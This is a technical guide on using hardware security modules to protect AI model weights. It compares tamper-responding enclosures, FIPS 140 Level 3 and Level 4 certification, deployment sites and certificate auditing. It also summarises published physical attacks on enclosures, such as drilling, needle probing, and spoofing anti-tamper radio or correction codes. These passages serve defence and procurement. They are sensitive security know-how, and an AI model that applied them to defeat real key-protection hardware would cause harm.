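A smaller hole may narrow a track without cutting it, which raises its resistance by an amount that is hard to measure in practice. One 6-mil track that fills a 10 cm square is about 33 m long. Removing half its width over a length of 0.15 mm adds as much resistance as another 0.15 mm of track, less than 0.0005% of the total. If the track is copper, warming it by one degree Celsius adds about 0.4%, several hundred times as much. Short circuits are easier to detect if the designer arranges the wiring so that neighboring tracks are far apart along the circuit, because contact between two of them then bypasses a long stretch of wire and changes the resistance considerably.

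Immler and colleagues note that certification schemes don't count a drilled hole by itself as a successful attack, because the attacker still has to do something useful through it. They assume that a real attack on a well-designed board would take several 0.3 mm holes or one hole of 3 to 6 mm.

### A cover that produces the key

A battery-backed enclosure needs uninterrupted power for its whole life. Immler and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by deriving the key from the cover, which leaves no stored key to erase while the module is off.

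In this design, the cover is a mesh of electrodes on an ordinary flexible circuit board. Any two neighboring electrodes have a small capacitance (ability to hold electric charge), and its exact value depends on tiny manufacturing irregularities, so no two covers are alike. A component that yields a secret from such irregularities is called a physical unclonable function (PUF).

In the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances and calculates a key from them. The module encrypts its secrets with this key, stores some correction data and discards the key. At every start it checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances again and recalculates the key. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements differ, the calculation gives a wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. Once the module is running, the key is in its memory, so the circuit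 has to monitor the cover continuously and erase the key on an alarm, as in a conventional design.

Capacitances vary a little with temperature and age, so the module uses correction data to get the same key each time. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, a later paper on the same type of cover, points out that this correction may also repair the effect of a drill. Suppose that normal use changes up to 5 of the measured values and a hole changes 8. A code that corrects up to 6 errors works as intended, but one that corrects up to 10 would let the attacker get the key. The largest normal variation must be smaller than the smallest change caused by an attack, and the gap between them may be narrow.

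Immler and colleagues evaluated 115 covers and report that their measurements, trial attacks and environmental tests support the design. They aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, not Level 4. Götte and Scheuermann object that the design limits board size and component height and needs expensive measuring circuits. Unlike a battery-backed module, it also gives an attacker unlimited time with an enclosure whose sensors are off. The protection then depends on how hard it is to measure the cover from outside without damaging it.

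### A mesh that spins

Fine meshes need specialized manufacturing. To avoid this, Götte and Scheuermann use a coarse mesh made from cheap circuit boards and spin it around the protected computer, which stays still. An attacker has to work on the mesh while it moves or stop it first, and accelerometers on the rotating part detect any braking.

Rotation makes the mesh harder to attack. At 500 revolutions per minute, a point on the mesh 10 cm from the axis moves at 5.2 meters per second and experiences an acceleration of 28 g (28 times normal gravity). Acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so slowing the mesh by only 5% reduces the measured acceleration by almost 10%, to about 25 g. An attacker trying to rotate with the mesh, which Götte and Scheuermann call a swivel chair attack, would need a robot, because a person half a meter from the axis would have to endure 140 g.

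The weak point is the axis, where the mesh moves slowest. In this example, its speed is only 0.26 meters per second at 5 mm from the center. Götte and Scheuermann suggest adding sensors there or using a compound rotation with no fixed axis, but they left hardening the shaft to product developers. They built a prototype to test whether they could transfer power and data to the rotating part and detect braking with an automotive accelerometer. A motor that must never stop also needs far more backup power than a static mesh, and its bearings wear out. I expect operators with thousands of racks to be less willing to adopt this design than a sealed card.

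### Radio waves inside a server case

A mesh suits a card or a small box, but wrapping a whole server in one is difficult. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tested a way to monitor a complete metal case with two antennas inside it. One sends a radio signal, and the other receives it after many reflections from the walls and components. Anything that enters the case changes the reflections.

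The system first records a reference measurement at many frequencies. It then keeps repeating the measurement and calculates a difference for each frequency. If a is the signal strength in the reference and b is the current strength, the difference is 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²). This is 0 when a and b are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. A 10% rise in signal strength gives 0.0045, and a doubling gives 0.2. The system averages the differences over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

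Staat and colleagues used a robot to push medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, they detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. They then tested a 19-inch server for ten days with its fans on and its processors alternating between idle and full load. Before the test, the system took 300 measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal operation. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid any false alarm, it detected a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm in 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle in 90 to 108 positions.

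These figures are for the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Detection was weak near the case walls. Staat and colleagues also left about 50 of the robot's 170 reachable positions, mostly in a region with poor reception, out of the long test. They set the threshold using the same ten days of measurements, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how the system would behave in its second year.

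The 2021 work assumed that an attacker couldn't predict the reflections well enough to imitate them. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who copies or simulates the case and transmits a false signal. The paper's defense is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector has two settings, so there are 2^64 possible patterns of reflection, and the attacker doesn't know which one is in use.

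The panel is also meant to solve a regulatory problem. The original system occupies 7 GHz of radio spectrum, much of which belongs to other services. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested 250 needle positions in a desktop computer. They missed no needles with the full 7 GHz, but missed 77.2% with a 20 MHz band and the panel in a fixed setting. Across 50 random settings at one frequency, the share of missed needles ranged from 36% to 70%. Choosing a good setting clearly helps, but even 36% is far too high for a device that guards a root key.

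### False alarms, batteries and shipping

An HSM erases its keys just as completely in a false alarm as in a real attack. The circuit must respond before it is clear whether an attack will succeed, so some false alarms are probably unavoidable. Lowering the sensitivity reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Continuous monitoring makes this trade-off severe. A circuit that takes four readings a second takes a million in less than three days. If one reading in a million wrongly triggered the alarm, the module would lose its keys about twice a week. To have an even chance of running for ten years without a false alarm, it would need an error rate below about one in 1.8 billion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists infrequent false alarms among the design goals for enclosures around AI accelerators, where a false alarm could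 disable an expensive chip.

Transport is particularly risky. The manufacturer activates the sensors at the factory because an unprotected module could be altered in transit without anyone noticing. The sensors must then withstand cold cargo holds, hot warehouses and vibration. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. The temperature limits in use can also be tight. IBM specified the 4765 for +10 to +35 °C.

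Battery life depends on how long the module spends unplugged, because most designs draw on the battery only when the server's power is off. A spare module on a shelf may therefore use up its battery sooner than one in service. For example, a 1,000 mAh battery lasts about 11 years at a constant 10 microamperes but less than four at 30. The HP module has two batteries on its main board and eight more on an expansion card. Staff have to change batteries without interrupting the supply, because a bungled removal can cause accidental erasure, according to Smith and Weingart.

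An accidental erasure may leave the hardware undamaged. IBM's designers worked out a procedure for reviving a card in this state but found no safe way to tell it from one that an attacker had opened, altered and rebuilt. The erased secrets had been the card's only proof of authenticity. IBM's support team decided not to offer revival. Operators should therefore budget for replacement modules and expect to restore the keys from a backup.

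Buyers also depend on few suppliers. Immler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a cover and an envelope once common in Level 3 and Level 4 modules were no longer made. An HSM manufacturer that loses its source of mesh has to redesign the most critical part of its product.

### State attackers and the lack of published breaks

As of 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no publicly reported, successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a University of Cambridge web page, describes how to obtain a key through the card's software but reports no known physical attack on the 4758.

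No one is known to have published a cheap, repeatable attack on Level 4 enclosures, which is reasonable evidence that a thief or a dishonest technician could not defeat one with ordinary tools. Such an attack would have been a notable result, and somebody would probably have published it by now. Researchers have published physical attacks on less well protected devices, including two payment terminals whose tamper sensors they bypassed with a needle.

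The absence of published attacks is much weaker evidence about what intelligence services can do, because they have no reason to publish. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for more than 25 years and that the results were still classified. Academic researchers rarely study these enclosures, and manufacturers tend to keep the details secret, as Staat and colleagues note. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

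RAND's list of attacks includes a few advanced methods because several experts testified that some states had used them, although no public evidence was available. Six of the 32 people RAND interviewed were information security specialists from national security agencies. RAND's ratings of what each class of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The ratings justify caution about a state with a well-equipped laboratory and several identical modules to practice on, but they don't document a break of any particular Level 4 enclosure.

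IBM designers Smith and Weingart had not managed to defeat the 4758 themselves, but they wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and described physical security as a continuing race between attackers and defenders. A module in service for ten years has to withstand tools that didn't exist when the laboratory tested it. If a module goes missing, the operator should assume that a capable state will eventually read its keys, whatever its certified Level, and should replace the root key and re-encrypt the stored weights under new data keys.

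## Choosing between Level 3 and Level 4, and where to put the module

Compared with Level 3, Level 4 mostly adds resistance to attackers who can reach the module with tools. If no attacker is likely to get that close, the extra money buys little protection. A buyer should therefore assess how secure the room is before comparing products.

### Who can be alone with the device

In a well-run guarded room, nobody is alone with the module. Thiergart and colleagues call for a vestibule at every entrance to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Only staff with the strictest vetting may work inside without an escort, and they must work in pairs. An attacker must therefore either recruit two people or finish in the minutes before the guards arrive. A Level 3 case may hold for that long. If it doesn't, the operator at least knows about the break-in and can start replacing keys.

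A rented cage is a locked area in another company's building, and that company's technicians may have to enter it to fix the cooling or swap a failed drive. One of them could spend an hour alone with the rack and come back the following week. That is also enough access for a side-channel attack, which neither Level rules out.

At a foreign site, the local authorities may seize the module. Their laboratory can then take its time working on a Level 3 case, whereas a Level 4 module has sensors on all sides that keep running until the battery is empty and the keys are gone.

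The time that matters runs from the attacker's first access until the operator has replaced the keys. If someone takes a module at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, the thief has had 62 hours. An alarm that goes off when the module stops responding cuts that to minutes and probably costs much less than a better enclosure.

Spare modules and backups need the same scrutiny. A Level 4 module in the data center adds little protection if a copy of its root key sits in a weaker device in an office safe.

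### Three ways to get Level 3

The traditional choice is an HSM that the company owns and administers itself. Entrust (2024) announced a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for its nShield 5 range, and Utimaco has one for its Se-Series. According to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, existing Se-Series customers only have to upgrade the firmware on site. Buyers at Level 3 can therefore choose between suppliers, although moving a root key from one make to another is seldom simple. The company must also look after batteries, spares and backups itself.

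With a cloud provider's HSM service, the provider's staff install, repair and remove the hardware, while the customer decides who may use a key. Marvell, a chip company, makes the LiquidSecurity cards behind Microsoft's Azure Key Vault and Azure Managed HSM, and reports a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate for them. Microsoft said at the time that it would begin adding the newly certified modules to its infrastructure, so a customer should ask which version handles its keys.

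For a company that already trains its models in that provider's cloud, this adds less risk than it may seem to, because the provider's staff can already reach the accelerators, where the weights are readable. With an HSM on its own premises, the company could refuse further requests for keys, but it couldn't take back weights that the cloud machines had already decrypted.

The newest option is an HSM inside each server. Microsoft is putting one of its own design, the Azure Integrated HSM, into every new Azure server. It generates, stores and uses keys in its own hardware, and Microsoft designed it to keep them out of the server's memory, even during use. As with any HSM, an intruder who controls the server can presumably still send it requests.

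Microsoft describes the device as "engineered to meet" FIPS 140-3 Level 3. That is a design goal, and Microsoft mentions no certificate in the announcement. A customer who needs a validated module should ask for the certificate number.

At a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, Microsoft also announced that it would make the HSM's firmware, driver and other software public. It has already published the firmware, together with an independent audit report. Outsiders can now check the code for mistakes and back doors, which few HSM manufacturers allow, but they still can't see flaws in the chip itself. A customer also needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to know that a particular server is running the published code. Microsoft says its design provides this.

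The company argues that central HSM services become bottlenecks and expose many workloads to a single failure, but it still uses Key Vault and Managed HSM to manage keys centrally. An AI developer would benefit from the same division. If the root key stays in the central service and each server's HSM holds only the keys that server needs, a technician who breaks into one HSM gets only that server's keys. If every server held a copy of the root key, an attacker could get it by breaking into the worst-guarded of thousands of machines.

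Microsoft planned to offer the feature first in its V7 virtual machines, so a customer who rents accelerators should check whether it is also available on accelerator machines.

### Which Level 4 modules are on sale

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated Level 4, sold by IBM and a small company called Private Machines. Their count is consistent with four certificates in the CMVP's records: two for IBM's 4769 card, one for the newer IBM 4770, and one for the ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines.

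All four are FIPS 140-2 certificates. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), the record for the 4770, gives an end date of September 21, 2026. The website sec-certs, which collects such records, gives the same date for one of the two 4769 certificates in *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and already lists the other as historical in *IBM 4769-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. Passing that date did not make the cards easier to break into, and a private company can still buy one based on the old test, but a US agency can't choose one for a new system.

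FIPS 140-2 was also less demanding than FIPS 140-3 in some ways. It did not require two-factor login at Level 4, and it let manufacturers pass environmental failure testing instead of building in environmental failure protection. A buyer who wants those features has to check the security policy for them.

Two possible successors are on the way. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the ENFORCER R2 was waiting for a FIPS 140-3 review in September 2025. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a module stays in this queue until the laboratory has paid a fee and the CMVP has staff available. After that, the CMVP, the laboratory or the manufacturer may delay the process. A listing therefore doesn't mean that a module is certified or indicate when it will be available.

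The other candidate is Utimaco's u.trust CSe-Series. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* promotes it as a Level 4 product but describes the validation as still in progress. NIST's *Certificate #3886* rates Utimaco's older, similarly named CryptoServer CSe-Series at Level 4 for physical security but Level 3 overall. That may be enough for a buyer concerned mainly with physical attacks.

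IBM's plans for a FIPS 140-3 successor to its Enterprise PKCS#11 cards are unclear. As of June 2026, atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, which lists certificates from the laboratory that tested those cards, showed no such successor, though IBM could have used another laboratory.

| Product | Rating | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | Level 4, FIPS 140-2 | Historical |
| IBM 4770 | Level 4, FIPS 140-2 | Historical |
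| Private Machines ENFORCER R1 | Level 4, FIPS 140-2 | Historical |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R2 | FIPS 140-3 review pending in September 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Utimaco CryptoServer CSe-Series | Level 3 overall, Level 4 physical, FIPS 140-2 | Historical |
| Utimaco u.trust CSe-Series | FIPS 140-3 Level 4 in progress, according to Utimaco | Unconfirmed |

None of these products has a confirmed Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-3. Buyers who need one should search the CMVP's database on the day they order and, if the certificate is still pending, make payment conditional on it.

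The IBM cards plug into a host machine, while the ENFORCER R1 is a stand-alone device. IBM supports the 4769 on some of its Z mainframes, so a buyer with ordinary servers has to check which versions of the cards work in them. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932*, the ENFORCER R1 manages keys for other machines through KMIP, a standard protocol that storage systems commonly use to request keys.

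Private Machines also sells the ENFORCER SRX1, a whole server in a tamper-responding enclosure. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* presents it as a partner product for Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and handing out secrets. With an ordinary HSM, the program that decides which machine gets a key usually runs on an unprotected server outside the module. Running that program inside the enclosure would protect it from a technician, although the validation wouldn't cover the customer's own software.

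### Speed and post-quantum algorithms

Speed is rarely the deciding factor for storage keys. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight in each server has 12,500 servers. If every server requests one data key after a restart, an HSM that unwraps 1,000 keys a second serves them all in 12.5 seconds. With a separate key for every accelerator, it needs 100 seconds, and loading the model weights may well take longer.

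A fast HSM matters more when an application needs a signature or a key exchange for every customer request. Marvell claims that a single card can hold a million sets of keys and handle 120,000 elliptic-curve transactions "simultaneously". That figure can't be compared with other manufacturers' operations per second because it doesn't include a time period. An HSM in the same server also avoids the trip over the network, which usually takes well under a millisecond inside one building. Microsoft names this as an advantage but gives no measurements.

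An HSM with post-quantum support offers algorithms that should withstand a large quantum computer. Such a computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most HSMs use for signatures and key exchange, but it would do little to weaken 256-bit AES, the usual choice for encrypting stored weights. The keys that sign accelerator firmware and protect traffic between sites are more urgent, because accelerators may check firmware for years against a public key that nobody can replace, and a spy can record traffic today and decrypt it later.

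Buyers can't rely on advertising to tell whether a module supports post-quantum algorithms. Utimaco promises "Post-Quantum Cryptography readiness" for the CSe-Series, which could mean anything from a working algorithm to a future firmware update. NIST lists no post-quantum algorithm among those approved for the IBM 4770. An automated search by sec-certs finds the name Dilithium, the algorithm on which NIST based its signature standard ML-DSA, in the security policy of the IBM 4769. The card's certificate doesn't include it among the validated algorithms, so a module may offer an algorithm that no laboratory has checked. It is safest to ask for a certificate that lists ML-DSA (signatures) and ML-KEM (key exchange) by name.

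| | HSM the company owns | Cloud HSM service | HSM in every cloud server | Level 4 module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Entrust nShield 5, Utimaco Se-Series | Azure Key Vault, Azure Managed HSM | Azure Integrated HSM | IBM 4770, ENFORCER R1 |
| Validated level | Level 3, FIPS 140-3 | Level 3, FIPS 140-3, for Marvell's cards | Designed for Level 3, no certificate announced | Level 4, FIPS 140-2 only |
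| Who administers it | The company | Provider runs the hardware, customer manages the keys | Provider runs the hardware, customer's workloads use the keys | The company |
| Speed | Varies by model; network trip unless the card is in the server | High according to Marvell; network trip | No network trip; no published rate | Varies by model; network trip unless the card is in the server |
| Choice of supplier | Several | Whatever the provider has installed | Microsoft | IBM and Private Machines, perhaps Utimaco |
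| Post-quantum support | Advertised; check the certificate | Ask the provider | Ask Microsoft | None on the IBM 4770's certificate |

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) aims at SL5, but it sets a FIPS level only for the encryption devices on links between sites, where it requires Level 3. FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services, already requires validated cryptography, and the task force says it deliberately asks for a higher validation level.

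For other uses of cryptography, the draft points to existing government frameworks and the organization's own policies. It sets no level for an HSM that holds a root key, so an operator can't cite the Level 3 figure as approval for that use.

The task force also isn't sure that Level 3 is enough for the links. The NSA certifies separate encryption equipment, called Type 1, for classified information, and only the government and its contractors can get it. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 the higher standard and say it may be preferable where the government cooperates, but they list the choice between the two as an open question.

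Level 4 would be an odd compromise here because it would make the encryptors harder to open, while a spy on a long-distance link is more likely to look for a flaw in the firmware or the protocol. The requirement for two encryptors from different suppliers addresses such flaws more directly.

Two devices in series are less reliable than one. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link works 99.8% of the time, and the expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. The encryptors must block traffic when they fail, and the task force has not yet decided how to provide backups for them.

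It also raises the larger concern that no number of encryptors may be enough to secure a long-distance connection against such attackers. If so, large amounts of data will have to be moved between sites on encrypted drives.

### The case for Level 4

Utimaco makes the usual argument for Level 4, which is that it suits HSMs at sites with no guards, such as cell towers and customers' factories, and HSMs that protect a key whose loss would do damage for years, such as a certificate authority's root key. A training cluster's root key fits the second case because it can unlock every checkpoint whose data key it has wrapped.

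A better argument for Level 4, for an AI developer, is that nobody independent may have examined the room. Thiergart and colleagues base their rooms on US rules for handling intelligence material, but they let the company's own security chief approve the result, and they ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An accredited laboratory has at least tested a Level 4 enclosure, and the enclosure still works if a guard takes a bribe or the module leaves the building.

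Physical security still matters, however, despite Utimaco's claim that its product "makes physical security irrelevant". Someone who carries the module away stops the work that depends on it, and side-channel attacks remain possible. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

### The case for Level 3 in a strong room

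In an AI data center, the accelerators hold readable weights and usually have much weaker protection than any HSM. A technician alone with the racks overnight will probably attack the accelerators rather than the Level 4 module. The room has to be secure whichever level is chosen, and guards and two-person access protect both the accelerators and the HSM.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, used to keep the root key for the domain name system's security in Level 4 modules called Keyper. The manufacturer discontinued them, and in 2024 ICANN began to use Level 3 modules from Thales. ICANN switched because the product line ended, so the change is weak evidence that Level 4 was unnecessary. Level 3 is defensible there because the modules spend nearly all their time in safes inside guarded rooms. An operator who picks a Level 4 module from one of two manufacturers needs a plan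 for moving the root key if that manufacturer stops making it.

Level 3 modules are also less likely to erase their keys by accident, because fewer events trigger an erasure. This is an advantage for a company that could lose days of training while people fetch a backup.

### Weighing the two

An operator can reconcile the two arguments by comparing what the module unlocks with what an intruder could take from the same room anyway. Suppose a company runs one finished model for customers at a rented site. If the HSM there holds the company's root key, a thief could use that key to open stolen copies of every other model. Keeping the root key at headquarters and giving the site a key that opens only the model it runs would be cheaper and safer than buying a Level 4 module for the site. A thief who extracts the site's key would gain little beyond what they could have taken from the accelerators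 nearby, so Level 3 is enough.

Level 4 makes most sense where a powerful key has to be in a place the operator can't trust. One example is a site that must restart without a connection to headquarters. Another is moving keys between sites, particularly if the weights have to travel on drives.

| Situation | Module | Where to keep the root key |
|---|---|---|
| Own guarded room, always two people present | Level 3 | In that room |
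| Rented cage that the landlord's staff can enter | Level 3 for keys that open only what runs there | At a guarded site |
| Foreign or unguarded site with a reliable connection | Level 3, with as few keys as possible | At a guarded site |
| Untrusted site that must restart on its own | Level 4, with keys for that site only | At a guarded site |
| Root key in transit | Level 4 | In the module, with a backup elsewhere |
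| Training in a provider's cloud | Provider's Level 3 service, plus the HSM in each server where available | In the central service |
| Links between sites under the SL5 draft | Two Level 3 encryptors from different suppliers, or Type 1 if the government cooperates | Not applicable |
| New system for a US agency | Active FIPS 140-3 certificate, in practice Level 3 for now | As the agency requires |

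## Checking what a validation certificate covers

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to one module, in the hardware and firmware versions listed in its record and configured as its security policy requires. A device in the rack may have the same product name and still differ from the certified module. An auditor can find most of these differences by checking public records and running a few commands.

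### Looking up a certificate

The CMVP keeps its certificates in a public database, which is easiest to search by certificate number. NIST's *Validated Modules* recommends that buyers ask the seller for a signed letter that gives this number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptographic services in the product.

1. Find the record. According to NIST's *Search* (2016), the basic search covers only active certificates, so the auditor needs the advanced search for historical and revoked ones.
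2. Check the status. The CMVP normally keeps a module on the active list for five years and then moves it to the historical list, which rules it out for new federal systems. A revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance.
3. Match the hardware and firmware versions to those that the device reports. If the seller's information and the record disagree, NIST concludes that the seller is not offering a validated solution.
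4. Read the level for each requirement area. The record gives the overall level and then the exceptions, including areas marked "N/A".
5. Read the caveat, which sets the conditions for the validation. Most caveats require a particular mode of operation, but some go further. For a software library called the Go Cryptographic Module, NIST gives no assurance about the strength of keys that users load from outside.
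6. Open the security policy and compare the approved mode and the operator's duties with what the staff actually do.
7. Save a dated copy of the record, because records change. sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2026) lists five validation dates for a single certificate between June 15 and September 11, 2026.

The product description is the least reliable part of the record, since the vendor writes it and NIST does not verify it. The standard has no requirements on a supplier's ownership, reputation or supply chain, so an AI developer worried about a state tampering with equipment before delivery has to investigate the supplier separately.

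### Validated, in process, compliant

Sellers use several phrases that sound like "validated" and mean less.

| Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Validated | An accredited laboratory tested the module, and the CMVP issued a certificate number |
| FIPS 140-3 Inside | The product contains a validated module, but the product itself is not validated |
| In process, pending or in review | Testing or review has begun, and the outcome is open |
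| Compliant | The manufacturer believes that the product meets the standard |
| Designed to meet | The manufacturer had the standard in mind; the phrase has no official meaning |
| Algorithm certificate | Testing covered a calculation such as AES, not the module that performs it |

On one page, Utimaco announces that its Se-Series has a Level 3 validation but describes its CSe-Series as "designed to meet" Level 4 physical protection. Meeting Level 4 in that one area would not make the CSe-Series a Level 4 module.

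A manufacturer's claim that a storage system contains a validated module can be true but leave open how the system uses the module. NIST points out that the validation gives no assurance that the product uses it correctly. For example, the system might encrypt model weights with the validated module but generate the key outside it.

NIST publishes one list of implementations under test at a laboratory and another of modules under CMVP review. An entry can stay for years. NIST's test list includes one from May 2024 alongside others from September 2026. Manufacturers can ask for their entries to be hidden, and 16 of the 201 entries on the review list were hidden in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). A missing name therefore doesn't prove that a seller is lying about a module being in process.

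The ENFORCER R1, a Level 4 module, spent at least 215 days on the review list in 2020 and 2021. sec-certs attributes 81 of those days to waiting for a reviewer, 33 to review and 99 to coordination. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, NIST removes modules from the list if they don't get a certificate within two years of submission. The manufacturer must then submit again and pay another fee.

### One security policy in full

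Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) covers a Level 3 plug-in card. The card has at least three certificates, which is the first problem for an auditor. sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2024) lists #4745, from July 2024. #4765 followed in August 2024 and #5329 in June 2026.

NIST's *Certificate #4765* has the caveat "Interim validation", which marks a simplified review that the CMVP introduced to reduce its backlog. Its end date is August 18, 2029, five years after issue, although NIST gives interim validations only two years on the active list. Certificate #5329 has the same end date but no interim caveat, so it is probably the better one to cite. The auditor should still ask Entrust which certificate covers the delivered card.

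The policy lists the exact values to look for:

| Item | Command | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Main firmware | `hsmadmin status` | 13.4.5-751-56c6f1db |
| Recovery firmware | `hsmadmin status` | 13.2.4-280-7f4f0c24 |
| Bootloader | `hsmadmin status` | 1.1.0-1245-b9bedfa or 1.4.1-0-edb84d6e |
| Card | `enquiry` | nC5536E or nC5536N, part PCA10005-01, revision 03 or 04 |
| Approved mode | `enquiry` | UseFIPSApprovedInternalMechanisms, FIPSLevel3Enforcedv2, StrictSP80056Ar3 |

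A validation certificate may not cover newer firmware. Entrust's *nShield 5s certifications* lists firmware 13.2 and 13.4 as validated under FIPS 140-3, but 13.5 as certified under Common Criteria, a separate international scheme. Staff who upgrade a card to 13.5 for Common Criteria may lose its FIPS 140-3 validation.

The commands run on the host server, so an intruder who controls the server could fake the output. The card can also sign a statement about its own configuration. An auditor who doesn't trust the host can request that statement and check the signature on another machine.

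The module's boundary is the heat sink and the outer edge of the epoxy resin on the circuit board. The host server and the smart card reader are outside it. Entrust also builds the card into two network appliances, the nShield 5c and the nShield HSMi, but the certificate covers only the card inside them. This validation didn't test the appliances' network software, where an attacker could find a flaw.

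A new card doesn't start in the approved mode. An administrator has to enroll it and then use the setting `fips-140-level-3` to create a "Security World", Entrust's term for a group of keys and the rules that protect them. Leaving the mode requires erasing the unprotected keys first. In approved mode, the card blocks the import or export of secret keys in readable form. That restriction matters a great deal for a root key, and the policy gives no such assurance for other modes.

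Entrust tells customers who don't need full compliance that they can use the default, unrestricted setting, and this may be common. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) reports that a sales engineer at a large HSM manufacturer claimed over 90% of customers with FIPS-enabled HSMs switch FIPS mode off. The figure is hearsay from one unnamed person on a security blog, but it is reason enough to check whether FIPS mode is on.

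The only physical protection in the policy is hard, opaque epoxy. Entrust lists no sensor that erases the keys when someone drills into the resin, and only an operator's command can zeroize the card. Level 3 doesn't require such a sensor for a solid block of resin, because it has no removable cover or door.

The card keeps some of its most important keys, including its module key, unencrypted in flash memory. Flash holds its contents without power, and the policy shows no battery or alarm that would get in a thief's way, so a thief could work on a stolen card for months. The thief would also need the encrypted key files that the card stores elsewhere, and possibly the shares of a key on smart cards. Even so, the card is much weaker against this attack than the IBM 4758, which has a tamper response.

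The card's environmental limits are wide for a data center. It shuts down without erasing its keys at temperatures below 2 °C or above 95 °C, or at supply voltages below 8 V or above 14.5 V. The hardness test used temperatures of 0 and 95 °C, so it does not measure how brittle the resin becomes in a freezer.

Entrust ships the card by ordinary carrier and requires the customer to inspect it for tampering on arrival and every month after that. The monthly inspections are a burden in a busy cluster, because twenty cards need 240 a year and staff may have to take a server out of service to see the whole card. An operator who skips them loses the main way of noticing an attack on the resin.

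The list of services also shows that any authenticated client can order the card to clear its working keys and restart, which an intruder could use to interrupt the cluster. One of the administrator roles can delete the system log, so the operator should copy the log to a machine that this administrator doesn't control.

The certificate's caveat requires customers to install and configure the card "as specified in Section 11.3", but that section contains only a one-sentence instruction to verify the approved mode. The installation steps are in Section 11.1 and the instruction to administrators is in Section 11.2, so an auditor should check all three sections.

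### The same reading for Level 4

The closest Level 4 match is the IBM 4770. In its security policy, IBM (2023) describes how the card meets Level 4 in all applicable areas of FIPS 140-2.

| | Entrust nShield 5s | IBM 4770 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Level 3, FIPS 140-3 | Level 4, FIPS 140-2 |
| Areas marked N/A | Operational environment, non-invasive security, other attacks | Other attacks |
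| Condition in the caveat | Installed and configured as in Section 11.3 | Operated in FIPS mode |
| Defense against opening | Hard epoxy and monthly inspection | Tamper-responding boundary |
| Hardware covered | Two models, two board revisions | Ten part numbers |

The IBM card's shorter list of exceptions is misleading because FIPS 140-2 had no side-channel area to mark as not applicable. Neither record is evidence that a laboratory measured the card's resistance to side-channel attacks.

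Matching versions also takes more care with the IBM card. NIST validated six of the part numbers with one set of firmware and the other four with a later set. The validation doesn't cover a card from the first group running the later firmware, even though that hardware and firmware were each validated in other combinations.

The version field in sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* refers to "excluded components", which are parts of the module exempt from the requirements because the manufacturer has argued that they can't affect its security. The reader has to check Section 1.4 of the module's security policy to find out which parts these are. Entrust lists none for the nShield 5s.

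### A patched module or a validated one

OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA in version 3.5 in April 2025. In November 2026, the CMVP issued the certificate for OpenSSL's FIPS provider, the part that does the validated cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, puts the delay at about 19 months.

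Customers then have to wait again while each manufacturer builds the validated version into its product and tests it. Some programs contain their own copy of OpenSSL, so updating the server's copy doesn't affect them. An auditor who finds the right OpenSSL version on a key server therefore has to check whether the program that connects to the HSM uses that copy.

The delay is more serious when new firmware fixes a security flaw. Until the CMVP processes an update, the certificate covers the old version with the known flaw but not the corrected one. 808bits describes a 2019 case in which Yubico had corrected the firmware of a faulty security key but could not ship replacements until the new version was certified.

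A private AI company without government contracts should usually install the fix. It bought a validated module for protection, and a flaw that attackers know about weakens that protection more than a missing certificate does. The fix can probably wait for the certificate if an attacker can exploit the flaw only by opening a device in a guarded room. A supplier to the US government may not have this choice, so its contract should allow patched firmware for a limited time once the manufacturer has submitted it for validation.

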